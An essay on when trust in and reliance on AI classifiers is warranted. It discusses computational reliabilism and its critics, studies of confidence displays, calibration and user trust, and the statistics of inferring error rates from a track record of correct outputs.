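A radiologist who has worked with a classifier for a year brings a general opinion of it to every new scan. Her trust is her expectation that it will usually be right in a certain kind of use, while reliance is a decision about one output. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use the term "reliance" where a person's final answer is either her own or the AI's. The radiologist relies on the classifier if she adopts its label, and on herself otherwise. A radiologist who trusts the classifier may still overrule a flag because she can see that a shirt button caused it, and one who distrusts it may follow a flag because she has no time to read the scan.

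Many researchers call a user's reliance on a classifier appropriate if she adopts a correct label in place of her own mistake, or keeps her own correct answer when the classifier is wrong. She can't apply this standard when she decides, because she doesn't yet know the true label. Trust is warranted when it matches the evidence available at the time. Suppose 98% of flags with a certain score from a certain scanner are correct, and she follows a hundred of them. About two will probably be wrong. Following those two was inappropriate by the first standard but warranted by the second, because nothing she knew distinguished them from the rest. A user who believes every label because the software looks professional may be right just as often, but her trust is not warranted.

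### Computational reliabilism

Most users can't trace how a classifier arrived at a label. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to whether to believe its results. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, the view that a person can be justified in believing an opaque system's result if a reliable computational process produced it. They proposed the theory for computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to machine learning.

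The theory builds on Goldman's process reliabilism but asks for more. For Goldman, a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody knows that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek also want reasons for thinking so, and Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four sources they name:

1. Verification and validation, such as a comparison of the classifier's labels with those of specialists.
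2. Robustness analysis, for example a test of whether slightly darker images get the same labels.
3. The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
4. Expert knowledge, including that of radiologists who know the system's typical mistakes.

A high success rate is only part of the evidence needed to trust a classifier's outputs. Durán, in *Beyond transparency*, illustrates this with a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals in about 1,850 identity photographs. The network had an AUROC of 0.954, which Durán describes as being right about 95% of the time, although AUROC measures discrimination, not accuracy. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues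 that the network's output could not justify believing that a man is a criminal, because nothing connects the network to what researchers know about crime.

A pattern in 1,850 photographs may come from how the two groups were collected, in which case it will disappear in new photographs. Background knowledge about crime or tumours helps a user judge whether a pattern is likely to hold elsewhere.

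### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys thinks that counting successes is the wrong way to judge an algorithm. If a face recognition program with an excellent record of identifying suspects names an innocent person, its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys argues that an error this serious can be enough reason to stop calling the program reliable.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that whether a serious error should change the user's opinion of a program depends on why the error happened. He proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, the user may have had bad luck and can keep her opinion of the program. This test won't work for a deterministic classifier, which repeats even isolated errors. With a prompted language model, a repeated error is evidence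 that the first wasn't due to chance in sampling, but it doesn't show how many other items have the same problem.

When an error is systematic, Durán asks which piece of evidence for reliability was at fault. For example, a face recognition program tested on bare faces may fail on people wearing surgical masks. He would suspend trust in the program only for masked faces. In another case, a system that scores patients for drug misuse flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Nobody had thought to check for that, and Durán proposes that people cross-check outputs that have serious consequences.

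Humphreys is right that success rates don't measure how serious the errors are. But withdrawing all trust after one serious error is too strict, since a program with an error rate of one in 10,000 will make about a hundred errors in a million uses. A user can take seriousness into account by requiring a lower error rate where errors would do more harm, just as the hospital chose a lower threshold because misses are worse than false alarms.

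### Whether the record carries over

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone can't justify belief in a deep learning model's reliability, even if the record is excellent and comes from fresh test data. One reason is that training can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave very differently in use. Another is that in some domains there are so many rare kinds of cases that, together, they turn up quite often. A test set can contain many rare cases and still miss most of the rare kinds.

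Scientists trust many instruments in conditions where they haven't tested them, but they rely on more than the instruments' track record. Someone who understands how mercury expands has reason to trust a thermometer at a temperature nobody has measured with it. With a neural network, people usually can't say which feature of the input it uses, so they don't know when that feature will stop indicating the right answer. Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in trusting these models, but on some basis other than track record alone.

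A computational reliabilist can accept most of this, because the theory never relied on the record alone and treats reliability as specific to a context. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. Given this disagreement, a Danish hospital could not rely on the American record without its own test. The disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the doctors may have been wrong or had different treatments available.

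A drawback of this reply is that the more carefully a user limits trust to conditions like those already tested, the less the theory helps her judge a new case. She has to know which differences matter, and for an opaque system she often doesn't.

### The person who relies and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt object that Durán and Formanek look for reliability in the wrong place. The theory is supposed to justify a person's beliefs, and a person forms a belief only after interpreting what is on the screen. In their example, a robot's display reads "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. So the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for the other.

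This difference can be large. In the hospital with two scanners, a radiologist who believes every flag makes 450 errors, while a colleague who uses the same classifier but knows to believe only the flags from scanner A makes 240.

Schmidt and Blatt also object that the theory doesn't say how much reliability is enough. They think the answer depends on the stakes, and they borrow a case from the theory of knowledge. You drive past your bank on a Friday, see long queues, and decide to come back on Saturday because you remember it opens then. It seems natural to say you know it will be open if a mistake would cost you only a small fine, but if a mistake would be disastrous, it seems you ought to check before claiming to know.

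Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect what you know or only what you should do. A radiologist doesn't have to settle this, because on either view she should check an output when an error would be bad enough. The views differ only on whether her belief was justified before she checked.

Few users can assess any of this alone, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify such systems. A certifier would need a list of the main design choices, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. It would also have to examine the users' training. Schmidt and Blatt work with a project that builds rescue robots, one of which maps radiation for police officers. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who enters a contaminated laboratory must know that it may miss other sources. A certificate is good evidence for the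 uses it covers, but certifiers still face the problem of choosing a reference class, because they have to decide which cases to test and group together.

### When reliability isn't enough

Courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release prisoners, and banks use them to decide who gets a loan. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that reliability can justify believing such a score, but deny that it can justify the decision. A prisoner must also be able to contest the score, for instance by pointing to circumstances that the model didn't consider, and somebody must be accountable for the decision. Since nobody can argue with the model, they want a moral "wrapper" of people and procedures around it to meet these demands.

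Computational reliabilism already includes some of this. Ferrario and colleagues count audits, incident reports and clear responsibility among the signs that a system is reliable and will stay so. Appeals can also improve the evidence about a single output. The woman with the pets had information that the scoring system lacked, and a procedure that let her present it would have corrected the error.

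But this treats an appeal as a means to accuracy, and Smart and colleagues think people are owed an appeal whether or not it improves accuracy. Even if a score is right for 999 of every 1,000 prisoners, the remaining prisoner has a claim to be heard. The two positions are compatible because one concerns what a judge may believe and the other concerns what the judge may do to someone based on that belief. A user may therefore have good grounds for trusting a classifier and still lack the right to act on its output alone.

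### Does displayed confidence help?

If a display shows how likely each output is to be correct, users might learn which outputs to rely on. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers. The workers used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They consulted a model that was 84% accurate, or 83% in a version that ignored marital status. They gained five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one.

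Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about "individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated. Seeing them helped people trust the model more when it was more confident, even when they had to hand over a decision without seeing the model's prediction. But it did not make their final answers more accurate. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions did not noticeably affect whether people trusted the right ones.

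Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing when to trust a model improves people's decisions only if they have knowledge the model lacks. Suppose a model has high confidence on 80 of 100 cases and gets 72 of them right, and has low confidence on the other 20 and gets 12 right, for an overall accuracy of 84%. A user follows the model on the 80 high-confidence cases and decides the other 20 herself. If she finds the same cases hard and also gets 12 of them right, overall accuracy stays at 84%. If she gets 16 right, it rises to 88%, and if she gets only 8 right, it falls to 80%.

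The workers were randomly assigned to the displays, so the study can show that the display caused the change in trust. With 36 people in each group, though, it could easily miss a small gain in accuracy, and the workers were not experts doing a familiar job. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies with similar results. People with AI support often did better than people alone, but on average they did not beat the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. Results were especially poor for prediction tasks, and showing confidence did not reliably help.

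People can become more accurate with an AI's help without learning when to trust it. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on spotting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 51% of the time. Information about the AI made people accept its advice more often, whether or not the advice was correct. Their accuracy rose because the AI was much better at the task than they were.

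### What users infer from an explanation

Most people who use a language model see only text, without a confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three are now old models. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with each model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

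In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

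The experiments are good evidence that wording and length affect trust. They are weaker evidence about how much people overestimate models in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63% of the selected questions right, so a participant who correctly judged a model's accuracy on ordinary questions would have overestimated its accuracy on these.

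A display can also mislead users by showing too little confidence. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared well-calibrated displays with overconfident and underconfident ones. Underconfident displays led people to reject good advice, and in two comparisons this reduced the accuracy gained from using the AI by an estimated 9.1 points (95% interval 4.8 to 13.3) and 6.2 points (2.3 to 10.1). These estimates come from a statistical model that divides the total effect into separate paths, and they depend on the assumption that nothing else explains why people who rejected more advice gained less.

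Even when the confidence shown to users is well calibrated, they may have to choose between accepting many errors and losing many correct answers. In a scenario in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a language model is wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence is calibrated but separates right from wrong answers poorly. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers, and a user would see fewer than 400 of every 1,000 answers.

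### How trust changes with use

Trust also depends on what users have seen before. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports experiments in which as few as five badly calibrated outputs lowered users' trust over many later interactions, and confident errors were especially damaging. The lower trust also made users and the system less effective together. When the errors affected only one type of input, users lost trust in the system for that type, so they were forming their own reference classes.

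This loss of trust is sometimes justified. Suppose a system claims 95% confidence in each output. If five of the first ten are wrong, it is almost certainly miscalibrated, since a calibrated system would make exactly five errors less than once in 10,000 such runs. If five of the first 500 are wrong, it has done better than it claimed, since we would expect 25 errors. A user who remembers the five errors but not the number of outputs can't tell these situations apart.

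*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people's trust grew as they saw a system make accurate predictions. When they trusted the system and it did worse than they would have, their trust dropped on the next task, and this drop was associated with worse performance. The system was more accurate than they were on average, so relying on it less tended to reduce their accuracy. The analysis was exploratory and followed people from one task to the next, so it can't establish that lower trust caused the worse performance.

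Long runs of correct outputs can make people check less. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored it for faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring for faults was their only task, participants noticed failures well in both conditions. Competing tasks therefore seem to be part of the explanation, and radiologists usually have many of them.

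Less checking also makes a classifier look better. Suppose it is wrong on 2% of scans and a radiologist checks one output in ten. Over 500 scans it will make about ten errors, but she has a 37% chance of finding none of them. If she finds none, she may trust it more and check even less.

Routine use could also affect skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The difference is six points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain some or all of the difference. If the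 doctors did lose skill, they would be less able to catch the AI's errors.

### After 500 correct outputs

Suppose a user has seen 500 outputs, all correct, and now faces an unusual item. If the outputs were independent and each had the same chance *e* of being wrong, the chance of 500 correct ones in a row would be (1 − *e*)⁵⁰⁰. This is 5% when *e* is about 0.6% and lower when *e* is higher, so statisticians take 0.6% as an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of correct outputs gives approximately the same limit.

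The limit assumes that she checked all 500 outputs. If she checked only 100, the limit is 3%. If she checked all 500 but would notice only half of any errors, it is 1.2%. The limit also assumes that the outputs are separate pieces of evidence. Fifty nearly identical images from each of ten patients could be worth little more than ten outputs, for which the limit is 26%.

Even if she did check all 500 properly and they were independent, the limit applies only to the average error rate over items like those she has seen. If a certain kind of item makes up a share *q* of all items, and the classifier is wrong on a share *r* of that kind, those errors contribute *q* × *r* to the overall error rate, so *r* can be at most 0.006/*q*. For a kind that makes up 5% of items, the limit is 12%. For one that makes up 0.6% or less, the limit is 100%, so the 500 successes don't rule out that the classifier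 gets every such item wrong.

For example, suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a rare metal implant, and the classifier mislabels every such scan. A user who checks 500 scans has a 61% chance of seeing no implants, and so no errors from this cause. Her limit of 0.6% is still correct, because these errors add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, but the classifier will be wrong whenever an implant appears.

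De Finetti's condition of exchangeability leads to the same conclusion. If she considers the new item exchangeable with the first 500, and considered every error rate equally likely before seeing any outputs, the chance that the next output is correct is 501/502, or 99.8%. The calculation no longer applies once she notices the implant, and a high score on this scan doesn't make it apply again unless someone has checked the scores on similar scans.

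Every scan is unusual in some respect, though, and she would never rely on the classifier if any difference were reason to doubt it. A metal implant, unlike a rare surname, is a reason for doubt because it changes the image the classifier receives. To tell which differences matter, she needs the other kinds of evidence in computational reliabilism, above all tests on altered images and expert knowledge of what affects the images.

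Whether she should check an output also depends on how bad an error would be compared with the effort of checking. Suppose an error is 100 times as bad as having to do a check, and a check always finds the error. She should then check any output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Her record shows an error rate below that for ordinary scans, so relying on the classifier for them is warranted as long as the scans and the system stay the same. For the scan with the implant, she has no evidence that the chance of error is below 1%. About 300 correct outputs on scans with such implants would provide that evidence. If neither the developer nor another hospital has tested that many, she should read this scan herself.
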